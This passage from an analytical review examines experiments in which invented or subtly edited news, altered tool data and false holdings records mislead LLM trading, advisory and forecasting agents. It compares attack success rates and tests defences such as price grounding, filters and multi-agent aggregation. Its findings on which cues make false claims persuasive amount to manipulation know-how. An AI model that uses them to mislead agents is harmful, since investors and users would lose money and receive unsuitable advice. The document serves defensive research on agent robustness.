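The same news can call for different orders depending on whether the agent already owns the stock. Good results might lead an agent without Brantholm shares to buy and one that already owns them to hold. Wang and Saxena tested eight false news items on five stocks. When the agent owned no shares, the items changed its decision in 58% of trials. When it owned shares, they never changed its decision, because it sold with or without them. If the agent behaves the same way over several days, a false item that makes it buy today also causes a difference tomorrow, when it sells shares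 that the clean agent never bought.

An agent's remaining cash limits what it can buy next. If it spends $900 of its $1,000 on the wrong stock, it has only $100 for a better one. Wang and Saxena's agent has no memory, but each day's prompt lists its position and cash, so an earlier mistake can still affect its later decisions.

### One edit, two changed decisions

Suppose Brantholm's shares cost $100 on day one, $105 on day two and $102 on day three. Two agents start with $1,000 each and spend all of it when they buy. Holding means keeping whatever shares or cash they have. On day one, a subtle edit makes Brantholm's growth look temporary to one of the agents. All the news on day two is genuine.

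| Day | Price | Clean decision | Clean portfolio | Misled decision | Misled portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | buy 10 shares | $1,000 | hold | $1,000 |
| 2 | $105 | hold | $1,050 | buy 9.52 shares | $1,000 |
| 3 | $102 | none | $1,020 | none | $971 |

The clean agent gains 2% and the misled agent loses 2.9%. Both of the misled agent's decisions differ from the clean agent's, so the attack success rate is 100%, although the misled agent read only one edited item. By day two the misled agent also judges the shares worth owning, and its order differs only because it does not own them yet.

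If the price on day two had been $95 instead of $105, the misled agent would have gained 7.4%, with the same edit and the same two changed decisions.

The results also depend on how a simulator calculates returns. If the FinMem and InvestorBench formula counts a hold as zero, the clean agent earns 4.9% on day one and nothing on day two, even though it still owns the shares. The misled agent still loses 2.9%. This formula treats each decision as a separate one-day bet, so it does not fully capture the cost of an inherited position.

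### Separating direct and inherited effects

Changed decisions tend to come in clusters. If the misled agent had not bought on day two, its decisions might have kept differing from the clean agent's until the two held the same position again. Sixty daily comparisons therefore contain less information than 60 independent ones. If the correlation between one day's difference and the next is ρ, and it fades at a constant rate over longer gaps, then

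effective number of days = number of days × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, a 60-day test provides about as much information as 20 independent days, so the margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all 60 days were independent.

Researchers could separate the effects by resetting the agent before each decision to the memory, position and cash that the clean agent had on that day. They would then add any misleading items for that day, record the decision and discard its other results. In the Brantholm example, the reset agent would start day two with ten shares, read genuine news and hold. The edit therefore directly changed one of the two decisions, and the other differed because of what the agent carried over from the first.

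The opposite test keeps the state from the attacked run but removes that day's misleading items.

| State at the start of the day | Genuine news | Misleading news |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean run | Clean decision | Direct effect |
| From the attacked run | Inherited effect | Both effects |

Once the clean and attacked runs finish, each of the other two combinations needs only one more decision per day. The reset must cover the agent's stored summaries and reflections as well as its news items.

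The total effect may not equal the sum of the direct and inherited effects. An inherited position can prevent a direct effect, as it did when Wang and Saxena's agent was already going to sell. Liu and colleagues don't count the two effects separately for AutoRedTrader, so its 16 changed decisions may include inherited ones.

### Financial advice based on altered risk scores

One experiment has made this kind of comparison for memory, using agents that recommend stocks instead of trading them. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) released the paper in March as *AgentDrift* and later retitled it *Sell Me This Stock*. They replayed 23-turn conversations with ten clients. On each turn, the agent looked up data and news on ten stocks, each with a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative), and recommended three to five of them in ranked order.

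In the manipulated sessions, Wu and colleagues altered what the agent's tools returned, including the risk scores, so that a speculative stock could look safe. They also added biased headlines, but they mainly tested altered tool data, and someone who can only edit news could not change a risk score.

The usual quality score, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), hardly changed between clean and manipulated sessions. It is higher when the stocks that experts consider most useful are near the top of the shortlist. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.744 in clean sessions and 0.723 in manipulated ones. Yet across the eight models in the latest version, 65% to 99% of turns contained recommendations that did not match the client's stated risk profile. NDCG did not reflect this because its formula does not include how much risk the client wants. When Wu and colleagues added a penalty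 for unsuitable stocks, the seven models in the March version kept only 51% to 74% of their clean scores.

The 65% to 99% range overstates the effect of the manipulation. In the March version, 46% to 78% of turns in clean sessions already contained a mismatch. A single unsuitable stock counted as a mismatch, and a shortlist of up to five stocks chosen from only ten would often include one.

To test the role of memory, Wu and colleagues gave Claude manipulated data but kept its memory clean. Claude recommended an unsuitable stock on 94.8% of turns, compared with 92.6% when its memory was contaminated too. Almost all the unsuitable advice was therefore a direct effect of the data Claude received that turn. They also scored how much the shortlists differed from those in the clean session.

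| Sessions compared with a clean session | Difference score |
|---|---|
| Manipulated data and memory | 0.384 |
| Manipulated data, clean memory | 0.314 |
| Clean data, manipulated memory | 0.186 |
| Biased headlines only | 0.176 |
| Second clean session, models used through an online service | 0.174 to 0.230 |

The last row makes the two rows above it hard to interpret. Claude was one of the models used through an online service, and the effects of memory and headlines were no larger than the differences between two clean sessions with those models. Wu and colleagues report that the headline effect was statistically significant, but if their test compared the score with zero, ordinary variation between clean sessions could also produce a significant result.

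Another result suggests little carry-over. When Wu and colleagues manipulated about a quarter of the turns, the difference score was 0.236, which is close to what it would be (about 0.23) if each manipulated turn affected only itself and the other turns varied by 0.174.

A trading agent could still carry errors forward in ways this experiment could not measure. The advisers held no positions or cash, and the clients' replies were fixed in advance. The advisers' memory had only four fields, while FinMem stores collections of news summaries and reflections.

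### TradeTrap's invented news and false records

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested agents that hold positions. The agents traded about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, in a replay of October 2025. Each started with $5,000 and paid no trading fees. The agents were either adaptive, meaning the model chose which tools to use, or procedural, meaning they followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and order.

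The attack on news replaced news and social posts about selected stocks with invented stories of crises and technological breakthroughs, but did not change the prices. It therefore does not show what subtle edits would do. The other three attacks in the table required access to the trading system.

| What Yan and colleagues altered | Adaptive agent, clean and attacked returns | Procedural agent, clean and attacked returns |
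|---|---|---|
| News and social posts | 11.59%, 5.26% | no clean run, 5.83% |
| Instructions to the agent | 7.81%, 0.89% | 0.91%, 0.57% |
| Stored trade records | 7.81%, 1.88% | 0.99%, −0.17% |
| Holdings reported to the agent | 7.81%, 9.83% | 0.91%, −61.02% |

The adaptive agent finished with about $5,260 after reading invented news, compared with $5,580 after reading genuine news. Its maximum drawdown was nearly the same in both cases, at 4.92% and 4.67% respectively. With genuine news, the agent at one time had 80% of its portfolio in a single stock. A 5% move in that stock would have changed the agent's return by four percentage points, so a few lucky trades could explain much of the gap.

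Yan and colleagues conclude that the procedural agent withstood invented news better, because its return stayed close to a clean baseline. But they do not publish a clean run of that agent with news. In the other tests its clean return was below 1%, so the invented news may have raised its return by about five percentage points. The setups may also have differed in other ways.

An agent's next order depends strongly on the holdings reported to it, as attacks on those reports show. Yan and colleagues kept telling the adaptive agent that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying. The stock did well and the agent's return rose, but its risk rose too. They always told the procedural agent that it owned some shares, so it kept selling. Because the simulator allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares, which loses money if the price rises), the agent lost 61% when the market rose.

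In TradeTrap, the agent received a false record of its holdings at every decision. Misleading news would not normally cause errors this extreme, because after a trade based on false news the agent still has a correct record of what it owns and can reverse the trade when better information arrives.

In a separate test, Yan and colleagues replaced the agent's data tools with a hijacked version that reported falls of about 60% in Microsoft and Apple, and the agent bought both. When the prices returned to normal the next day, the agent sold everything. A day later, it listed nine Apple shares that it no longer owned and made no trades. Yan and colleagues call this a hallucination, but according to their log, that day's input showed that some holdings remained. The agent may have relied on a bad record instead of misremembering its own trade.

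### One false item or one every day

Wang and Saxena tested how the effect of invented news builds up over two months. For each of six stocks, the agent had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow another $10,000. The invented news included a bullish item claiming that several sources had found reasons to expect a price rise, and a bearish item reporting the chief executive's arrest.

Averaged over six stocks, a single false item had little effect on the agent's final equity (its portfolio value minus the loan). The bullish item raised it by $30 and the bearish item by $125. Larger gains and losses on individual stocks may have cancelled out.

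Repeating the false news throughout the test had a much larger effect. The table shows how much final equity and maximum drawdown changed from the clean run, averaged over three runs per stock.

| Stock | Bullish news: equity | Bullish news: drawdown | Bearish news: equity | Bearish news: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 points | $0 | 0.0 points |
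| Alphabet | +$668 | +6.5 points | −$783 | −4.5 points |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 points | +$353 | −5.6 points |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 points | −$799 | −8.1 points |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 points | −$670 | −4.7 points |
| Mean | +$1,309 | +7.9 points | −$309 | −4.1 points |

Micron accounts for much of the average gain from bullish news. The median gain was $746, and the mean without Micron was $590. The gain also came with more risk. On Microsoft, the misled agent earned $503 more than the clean one, but its maximum drawdown was 16.7 points larger. A customer who looked only at the final balance would not notice that the agent had taken risks the genuine news did not justify.

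Bearish news made the agent sell or stay out of the market. The agent missed some gains but also avoided some falls, so its average drawdown shrank. For Microsoft stock, bearish news made no difference, perhaps because the agent trading without it had no shares to sell.

These results depend heavily on how stock prices moved during those two months. Bullish news led the agent to put $16,000 to $17,000 into a stock. An extra $16,000 in shares earns $1,309 if the price rises by about 8%, whatever the reason for buying them. If the price had fallen by 8%, the same attack would have cost the agent about as much.

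### Why changed decisions need not lose money

A changed decision loses money only when the clean decision would have done better. Ignoring trading costs, the average loss is

average loss = number of changed decisions × average advantage of the clean decision

Suppose an attack changes 16 decisions, each of which moves the agent into or out of an asset for one day. If the clean decision is better by an average of 0.1% of the portfolio, the attack lowers the return by an average of 1.6 points. But if the asset moves about 3% a day and the days are independent, chance alone would typically shift the result by 3% × √16 = 12 points in either direction. So it is not surprising that most of the attacked runs in the AutoRedTrader test earned more than the clean run. Detecting an average loss of 1.6 points amid that much variation would take about 440 separate test periods.

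If an agent's decisions based on unedited news are no better than guesses, changing them loses no money on average, apart from trading costs. The agent's owner may still end up with more risk than they wanted, or with trades that benefit the person who edited the news.

Steady results do not show that an agent is hard to mislead. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models on cryptocurrency trading under four increasingly strong manipulations of market data. The scores of seven models varied by less than one point. They infer that these models followed fixed strategies and hardly adapted to the market. Such an agent may ignore misleading data, but it probably makes little use of genuine data too.

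### Variation between runs

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. If the clean agent in the Brantholm example had held on day one because of its seed, it would also have lost 2.9%.

Wu and colleagues measured such chance differences by repeating clean sessions. The models they ran on their own hardware, without random sampling, gave the same shortlists each time. For the models they used through an online service, clean and manipulated sessions differed only 1.75 to 2.21 times as much as two clean sessions did, so ordinary variation was about half as large as the whole measured difference.

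Averaging several runs reduces this problem. If returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of *s*, and researchers make *m* clean runs and *m* attacked runs, then

standard deviation of the difference in average returns = *s* × √(2/*m*)

Yan and colleagues publish one return for each condition and do not report how much it varied. If returns had a standard deviation of four points across repeated runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the 6.3-point gap between genuine and invented news could easily be due to chance. With ten runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between their average returns would fall to 1.8 points, and a 6.3-point gap would be hard to explain by chance.

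If Micron's shares rose during the two months covered by Wang and Saxena's test, the bullish news would have looked profitable no matter how many times they repeated the test. Testing the same attack in rising and falling markets would show how much of the gain came from the period they chose.

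## Whether small edits mislead agents more than invented news

Liu and colleagues argue that subtle edits threaten trading agents because they are hard to detect and can still change decisions. But an edit that is hard to detect may also be easy to ignore once the agent reads it. A misleading item changes a decision only if it passes any filter in front of the agent, the agent retrieves it, and the agent then decides differently because of it:

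chance of a changed decision = chance of passing the filter × chance of retrieval × chance of changing the decision once read

Each chance applies only to items that passed the earlier stages. Suppose an agent retrieves half of the Brantholm items that pass its filter, whether edited or invented. This figure and the others in the table are made up for illustration.

| Item | Passes the filter | Agent retrieves it | Changes the decision once read | Overall |
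|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, strong filter | 90% | 50% | 25% | 11.3% |
| Invented, strong filter | 20% | 50% | 62% | 6.2% |
| Edited, no filter | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Invented, no filter | 100% | 50% | 62% | 31.0% |

Edits mislead the agent more often than invented news when the strong filter is in place, but less often when there is no filter. Once the agent reads an invented item, that item is about 2.5 times as likely as an edit to change its decision here, so edits mislead it more often only if they pass the filter more than 2.5 times as often. Near-chance detection scores suggest that many edits would pass, but these scores help estimate only one of the three chances.

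### False claims placed in the prompt

Wang and Saxena's main experiment measures how likely a misleading text is to change the agent's decision once the agent has read it. They put each text directly into the agent's prompt, so it did not have to pass a filter or turn up in a search. They wrote 25 texts of five kinds and tried each one ten times on each of 15 stocks, for a total of 3,750 decisions. Another 3,000 decisions tested instruction-style attacks (prompt injection), and smaller tests brought the total to about 10,000.

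| Kind of text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Concrete false fact, such as a chief executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Made-up technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators, presented as all that matters | 52.5% |
| Vague shift in sentiment | 50.7% |
| All five kinds | 61.7% |
| Instruction-style attacks | 13.8% |

None of the 25 texts is a small edit to a genuine news item. Some are invented news and others are closer to slanted commentary, so the 62% average doesn't measure invented news alone.

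None of the 150 clean repeats changed a decision, which rules out the model's randomness as an explanation. But adding any text at all might have changed decisions, as Wang and Saxena acknowledge. A harmless paragraph of the same length would have been a better control.

The number of decisions also makes the experiment look larger than it is. The model ran at a low temperature and gave much the same answer each time, so the ten repeats add little information. On three of the stocks the success rate was exactly 40%, as it would be if ten of the 25 texts always worked and the other 15 never did. The experiment effectively has closer to 375 observations (25 texts on 15 stocks), all from one trading day.

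A smaller test, with 22 invented events and 990 decisions, included some claims that an edit could also produce. A false report that earnings had beaten expectations changed 71% of decisions, compared with 49% for a false report of a cut in the company's forecast, 40% for an analyst's downgrade and 22% for an earnings miss. A rumour about export controls changed the most decisions, 87%. Someone editing an earnings report is mostly limited to claims about earnings, so they have less freedom to choose the most effective kind of event than someone who invents news.

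The figure for an earnings miss is low partly because the agent owned no shares. If it was already going to hold, bad news often left its decision unchanged. The same would apply to a bearish edit.

Wang and Saxena also gave the agent news that named a different company from the one it was trading, and this changed only 7% of decisions. A wrong-entity edit that moves good news from Brantholm to Ostrey might therefore have little effect on an agent trading Brantholm, except that the agent would miss the real news.

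### Credibility cues

One of the two most effective texts reported a chief executive's arrest and changed the decision every time. When Wang and Saxena removed either the source or the signs of urgency, such as "BREAKING", the success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Adding a hedge, such as a mention of unconfirmed reports, cut success rates by 60% to 80%. Text length made little difference.

They conclude that the agent responds more to credibility cues than to the claim itself, which they describe as unchanged. But some of the words they removed carry information. They count "trading halt" as a source, although a halt is itself an event. "This morning" is a sign that the price may not yet reflect the news. A report of an arrest without a date or a named authority is weaker evidence, and a careful human trader might ignore it too.

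The fall to 0% also comes from one claim about one stock, repeated five times at a low temperature. A small change in the agent's confidence could produce it. If the agent sells whenever it is at least 60% confident in bad news, a drop in confidence from 65% to 55% is enough to change it from always selling to never selling.

If cues do matter this much, subtle edits have an advantage, because a genuine agency report already has a date and named sources. Someone inventing a story has to add them, although that takes almost no effort. The hedging result is the closest Wang and Saxena come to testing a subtle edit. If adding a hedge to a false claim weakens it so much, removing one from a genuine rumour might strengthen the rumour considerably.

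### What the agent was about to do

Without an attack, the agent would have chosen to hold ten of the stocks and buy the other five. Made-up indicators changed 91% of the hold decisions and 12% of the buy decisions. Concrete false facts changed 69% of the hold decisions and 100% of the buy decisions.

Wang and Saxena explain the 12% by saying that fake indicators cannot overturn a purchase that the real ones support. A simpler explanation is that they wrote the fake indicators to look bullish, so an agent that was already going to buy had no reason to change its decision.

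Attack success rates ranged from 34% on Microsoft to 87% on Amazon, a wider gap than between the most and least effective kinds of text. Even instruction-style attacks changed 51.5% of decisions on Amazon, compared with none on Apple, so the agent may have been close to changing its decision on Amazon regardless of the text. Each stock had only one clean decision, so the test cannot separate the effect of the stock from that of the agent's intended decision. A fair comparison of edits with invented news would have to use the same stocks and intended decisions for both.

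### Results by model

Wang and Saxena retested five of the strongest texts on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. Two of the texts stated concrete false facts.

| Model | Decisions changed by false facts | Decisions changed by all five texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 45% |

False facts changed less than half as many of GPT-5's decisions as GPT-4o's, and none on the two stocks that GPT-5 was going to leave alone. The two models' averages are still almost the same, because made-up indicators misled GPT-5 60% of the time and never misled GPT-4o. The paper concludes from these averages that a reasoning model such as GPT-5 is no safer than GPT-4o. But the indicator comparison rests on a single text and five stocks, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5 is worse at checking indicators.

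In most of the tests, the misleading text appeared at the end of the prompt under a label that marked it as adversarial. Wang and Saxena also placed it at the top of the news as an ordinary headline with no label. They used the 12 event texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini and counted only changes between buy, sell and hold.

| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the top |
|---|---|---|
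| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude appears immune in one column but is misled nearly half the time in the other. The columns differ in both the label and the position, so either could explain the difference. The right-hand column is the better guide because a real feed wouldn't label edited or invented items.

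The strongest claims still changed every decision on the three stocks tested, even with up to 240 other headlines in the prompt. However, those headlines were general market news that Wang and Saxena had made up, and none of them contradicted the claim. An edit is more likely to be contradicted than an invented story. If someone changes Brantholm's growth from 8% to 12%, other outlets will probably still report 8%, whereas if someone invents a cancelled order, other outlets will report nothing, and an agent may not notice the missing coverage.

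### Why 62% and 26.67% are not comparable

The 62% for invented news and AutoRedTrader's attack success rate of 26.67% for edited news come from tests that differ in almost every other respect, so they are not good evidence that invented news is more than twice as effective.

| | 62% result | 26.67% result |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and period | 15 US stocks, one day | Bitcoin, 60 consecutive days |
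| Agent | One call to GPT-4o-mini, no memory | InvestorBench agent with memory, model not named |
| Misleading text | Invented or slanted texts | Edited and restyled news |
| How the agent received it | One text placed in the prompt | Retrieved from a pool, 69% of retrieved items planted |
| Changes to the agent's instructions | None | Biased system prompt |
| What counts as success | Different action or quantity | Different decision |

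The rule for counting an attack as successful probably explains little of the gap. The quantity changed while the action stayed the same in only 4.9% of Wang and Saxena's successful attacks, so counting only changes in action would lower the success rate from 62% to about 59%.

The other differences are harder to adjust for. AutoRedTrader's biased instructions probably raised its success rate, and the agent's memory may have raised it too, through changes carried over from earlier days. Genuine items retrieved alongside the planted ones may have lowered it. Bitcoin also has no chief executive or earnings, which rules out some of the most effective false claims, such as an arrest or an earnings miss.

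AutoRedTrader's own results cannot settle the matter either, because LIFE and the other attacks in that test also started from genuine items.

### Invented articles in a news archive

Studies of forecasting models, which read news and estimate the probability of an event, give better evidence on retrieval. Their developers can check the estimates against what happened. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added invented articles to an archive of 17.4 million news articles. They then tested three forecasting systems, built on small open models, on 500 questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark.

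For each question, a system searched the archive, rated the results for relevance, summarised the best ones and took the median of five forecasts. The invented articles argued for one answer, which was "yes" in the most detailed test. In that test, Lu and Zhang counted how many forecasts rose from below 50% to above it.

| Invented articles per question | Forecasts moved above 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
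| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

The false claims account for only part of this effect. About 12% of forecasts crossed 50% when Lu and Zhang just reran the system, and 30% moved above it when they added five balanced articles on the topic. Five misleading articles moved another 44% of forecasts compared with the balanced ones. Across the three systems, the misleading articles shifted probabilities by an average of 13 to 23 percentage points more than the balanced ones did, depending on the system and the direction of the attack.

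The systems retrieved 84% of the invented articles. The relevance check then rated them 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. An article written to answer a question is naturally relevant to it, so filtering for relevance can raise the share of invented news in what a model reads.

Labelling the articles as coming from a major news agency, an obscure website or a common outlet made almost no difference to the shifts, which were 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 points respectively. Wang and Saxena contrast this with their own result and suggest that attribution affects a trading agent but not a forecaster. But Lu and Zhang changed the publisher's name on an otherwise identical article, while Wang and Saxena removed words from the claim.

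These forecasting systems were poor even on genuine news. The best system that read news had a Brier score of 0.184. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Ignoring the news and always answering 15%, the share of questions that ended in "yes", would have scored 0.127. When five articles per question argued against the system's original forecast, its score rose to 0.372. A system that already gives the news too much weight may be unusually easy to mislead.

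### A direct comparison

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested newer models and compared invented articles with edited ones. They asked the models for forecasts on 183 questions about stock returns and 308 from prediction markets. Their main measure is the reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts that switched to match the misleading article, out of those that originally pointed the opposite way.

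An invented article placed first among the five items a model read reversed 82% of the stock forecasts from Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash, 75% of those from Claude Sonnet 5, and 97% of those from Grok 4.20. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions, compared with 64% for an invented one, so most of the effect came from the false claim rather than the extra text.

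To compare edits with invented news, Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in each of 46 genuine news passages. As a filter, they had the forecasting model read each item separately and judge whether it was fabricated.

| | Invented article | Genuine item with one fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the filter | 99.7% | 34.8% |
| Retrieved by the system's own search | 16.7% | 26.1% |
| Forecasts reversed, no filter | 74.4% | 31.8% |
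| Forecasts reversed, with filter | 23.3% | 31.8% |

Without the filter, invented articles misled agents far more than edited items did, but with it, edited items misled them somewhat more, as in the Brantholm example. The filter removed 34.2% of genuine passages, almost the same share as of edited ones, so it apparently could not tell the two apart at all.

About 16.7% of forecasts also reversed when Zhang and Stadie ran the system twice with no misleading article. Subtracting this leaves an effect of about 58 points for invented articles and 15 for edited ones. The three chances can then be multiplied:

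invented, no filter = 0.167 × 58 ≈ 9.6 points
edited, no filter = 0.261 × 15 ≈ 3.9 points
invented, with filter = 0.003 × 0.167 × 58 ≈ 0.03 points
edited, with filter = 0.652 × 0.261 × 15 ≈ 2.6 points

These estimates are rough because they combine results from different sets of questions. An invented article had nearly four times the effect of an edited one once the model read it, but the system retrieved edited articles about 1.6 times as often. Edited articles would therefore mislead the model more overall only if they passed a filter at least 2.4 times as often as invented ones. If a filter stopped half of the invented articles and none of the edited ones, invented news would still mislead the model more.

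Edited articles may not have the same retrieval advantage over invented ones in other systems. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems in which eight or ten agents each run their own searches. The rebuilt systems retrieved the invented article in about 90% of runs. If a system finds nearly every invented article, edits gain little from being easier to find.

The change in ranking with the filter could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (16% to 31% for invented articles and 21% to 43% for edited ones). Without the filter, the intervals are far apart.

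The two kinds of item were also poorly matched. They covered different stories, and the edited items were single passages of about 220 words, while the invented ones were articles of 300 to 500 words. The invented events could also be much more serious than a single changed fact. For example, one invented article reported a surprise $2.5 billion fine for Disney that would cut its annual earnings by about 7%. Some of the gap between 74.4% and 31.8% may reflect how good or bad the news was, rather than whether it was invented or edited. Finally, the models made forecasts and did not trade. A forecast that moves from a small rise to a small fall counts as a reversal, but an agent might hold in both cases.

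### Plausible inventions and obvious falsehoods

Liu and colleagues contrast subtle edits with "explicit falsehoods", but invented news need not be obviously false. A report that a water utility has cancelled an order from Brantholm could be entirely false and still sound routine, whereas most readers would notice at once if a report falsely claimed that Brantholm had bought every water utility in Europe.

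The experiments with invented news tested only plausible news. Wang and Saxena chose events that could believably appear in a short post, and Zhang and Stadie had a person review every article before using it. Small edits might well mislead agents more than obvious falsehoods do, but that would not mean they mislead agents more than plausible inventions do.

It is also hard to predict which false information an agent will notice. GPT-4o ignored made-up indicators that contradicted the real ones in its prompt, but GPT-5 often acted on them. The TradeTrap agent that bought Microsoft and Apple treated false price falls as real, though a human trader would probably have checked them. Edits can also be obviously false, like the one that gave Nvidia an impossible fall.

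Zhang and Stadie's filter caught nearly all the invented articles, even though they had passed human review. But it also removed 47% of genuine articles containing fresh news, so it may have reacted partly to events the model had never heard of, rather than to signs that the articles were false. An invented article about a minor event, such as a small cancelled order, might pass the filter more often.

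### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could start from several hundred genuine news items and write matched versions of each one. For the Brantholm item, the versions might be:

| Version | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Original | Revenue rose 8% because of strong demand from water utilities |
| Restyled original | The same facts, reworded by the model that writes the other versions |
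| Subtle edit | Revenue rose 8% because of favourable exchange rates |
| Plausible invention | A water utility has cancelled a large order |
| Obvious falsehood | Every water utility in Europe has stopped buying pumps |

The subtle edit and the plausible invention should have the same date, length, named source and style. They should also be equally relevant to the price. Replacing the cause lowered the rough revenue forecast by about $0.17bn, so the cancelled order should be worth about that much. Analysts who don't know the purpose of the test could judge whether the two versions are equally bad news.

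Researchers would then measure each chance separately. To measure the chance of passing, they would run all the versions through the same filter, set to block a fixed share of genuine news, such as 1%, 5% or 20%. To measure retrieval, they would add each version to the agent's news pool, once beside the original and once in its place. They would test both because an outsider can only add an item, while a dishonest publisher can replace one. To measure the effect of reading, they would put each version directly into the prompt of an agent reset to the same memory, position and cash. The effect of an edit would be the share of decisions that moved in the intended direction, minus the same share for the restyled original.

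Multiplying the three probabilities may not give the right answer, because if the filter stops the most alarming items, those that pass will be less persuasive than average. A complete run, with the filter and the agent's own search, would test whether the multiplication is accurate.

A second comparison could drop the requirement that the edited and invented stories matter equally, and let the invented one be as dramatic as its writer likes. This would show which method a manipulator would prefer, while the matched comparison would show whether editing a real story has any advantage in itself.

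A study would need about 430 stories for each version to detect a difference as large as the one Zhang and Stadie reported (31.8% against 23.3%) four times out of five, by the standard formula for two separate samples. They had 46 questions for the edited items and 100 for the invented ones. Using every story in all its versions would reduce the number of stories needed if agents tend to be misled about the same stories whichever version they read.

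## Checks that reduce the effect of misleading news

A careful edit often leaves no sign that a detector could find from the text alone. Most other checks therefore use outside evidence, such as recent prices, a company's accounts or a second outlet's report. Others change how the agent reaches its decision or how much it can trade, and leave the news itself unchanged.

### Comparing the news with recent prices

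In one version of the AutoRedTrader test, Liu and colleagues gave the agent a summary of recent price movements before each decision. They call this time-series-informed grounding. The system takes a window of daily data, such as the last 30 trading days, and calculates six indicators:

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Price | The adjusted closing price |
| Return | The change since the previous day |
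| Volatility | How much returns varied over five days |
| Drawdown | The largest fall from a peak over 20 days |
| Trend divergence | The gap between the short-term and long-term trends |
| Anomaly | How far the price departs from its usual pattern |

The system then looks for earlier windows with similar indicators and checks how the price moved next. The summary covers both the current window and those past outcomes. It gives the agent a reason to rely less on news that conflicts with the market data, but it does not judge whether a news item is true.

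With the summary, the attack changed 11 of the 60 decisions instead of 16, and the exposure rate fell from 69% to 41.66%. The lower exposure is puzzling, because the method as described does not filter what the agent retrieves. The summary may have affected the agent's later searches by influencing its stored notes. The agent read about 13 planted items per changed decision without the summary and 11 with it. The attack may therefore have changed fewer decisions because the agent read fewer planted items, not because the agent resisted them better.

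The drop of five changed decisions could also be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report only one clean run, apparently without the summary. If they compared both attacked runs with that run, the summary itself may have caused some of the 11 changes, and it would protect the agent better than the results suggest. A clean run with the summary would separate the summary's effect from the attack's and show whether the agent also started to ignore genuine news.

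The past periods may also have offered little evidence. Liu and colleagues used two months of Bitcoin data for the grounding, which contain only two non-overlapping 30-day windows. If the test covered the same two months, the agent had no complete window for the first 30 days.

The check could even make a false item more convincing if the item agrees with the recent trend. Suppose Brantholm's shares have fallen for 30 days, and kept falling after most similar periods in the past. The genuine item attributes the company's growth to strong demand, and the edit changes the cause to exchange rates. The edited item fits the falling price better, so the summary would make the agent more likely to believe it. Price charts are public, so an attacker could choose an edit that fits the trend.

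An agent that follows trends may already be about to sell, and a false item that agrees with the trend would then have less effect, though it could still turn a hold into a sale. Liu and colleagues did not test such items separately. The summary would also encourage the agent to doubt genuine news that a trend is about to reverse, just when that news is most valuable.

### Dividing the work among several agents

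Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three multi-agent arrangements. In the first, a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the second, three analysts separately assess the company's fundamentals, price indicators and market sentiment, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader. In the third, a debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader reads the whole discussion.

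They tried five texts on eight stocks, five times each, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the action.

| Arrangement | All five texts | Concrete false fact | Claim attributed to several sources | All five, against the arrangement's own clean decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| Chain | 28% | 12% | 53% | 31% |
| Aggregator | 9% | 12% | 10% | 9.5% |
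| Debate | 74% | 100% | 88% | 83.5% |

The first three columns of results use the single agent's clean decision as the baseline for every arrangement. The last column shows that this choice of baseline made little difference to the aggregator's result.

None of the arrangements removed the false claim, which appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run. Wang and Saxena argue that the aggregator compared the claim with the other analysts' assessments and gave the trader a hedged summary, which the trader did not act on. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until they seemed to agree, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation.

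The five texts were invented or slanted rather than edited from genuine news. A report of an arrest looks out of place beside normal accounts and prices, which gives the aggregator some basis for discounting it, but a false explanation for Brantholm's growth may not conflict with any of the other analysts' information. The aggregator might also hedge a genuine report of an arrest, but Wang and Saxena did not test this.

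Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, found a similar benefit from separating the analysts. They had a language model write plausible but strongly negative posts about Apple, which made up 15% to 75% of the posts that a social media analyst read. Two other analysts covered news and company fundamentals, and one or more coordinators combined the three reports. The table shows how much the posts changed the cumulative return, in percentage points, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o-mini.

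| Arrangement | 15% of posts | 45% of posts | 75% of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator for good signs, one for bad | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators, each focusing on two analysts | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

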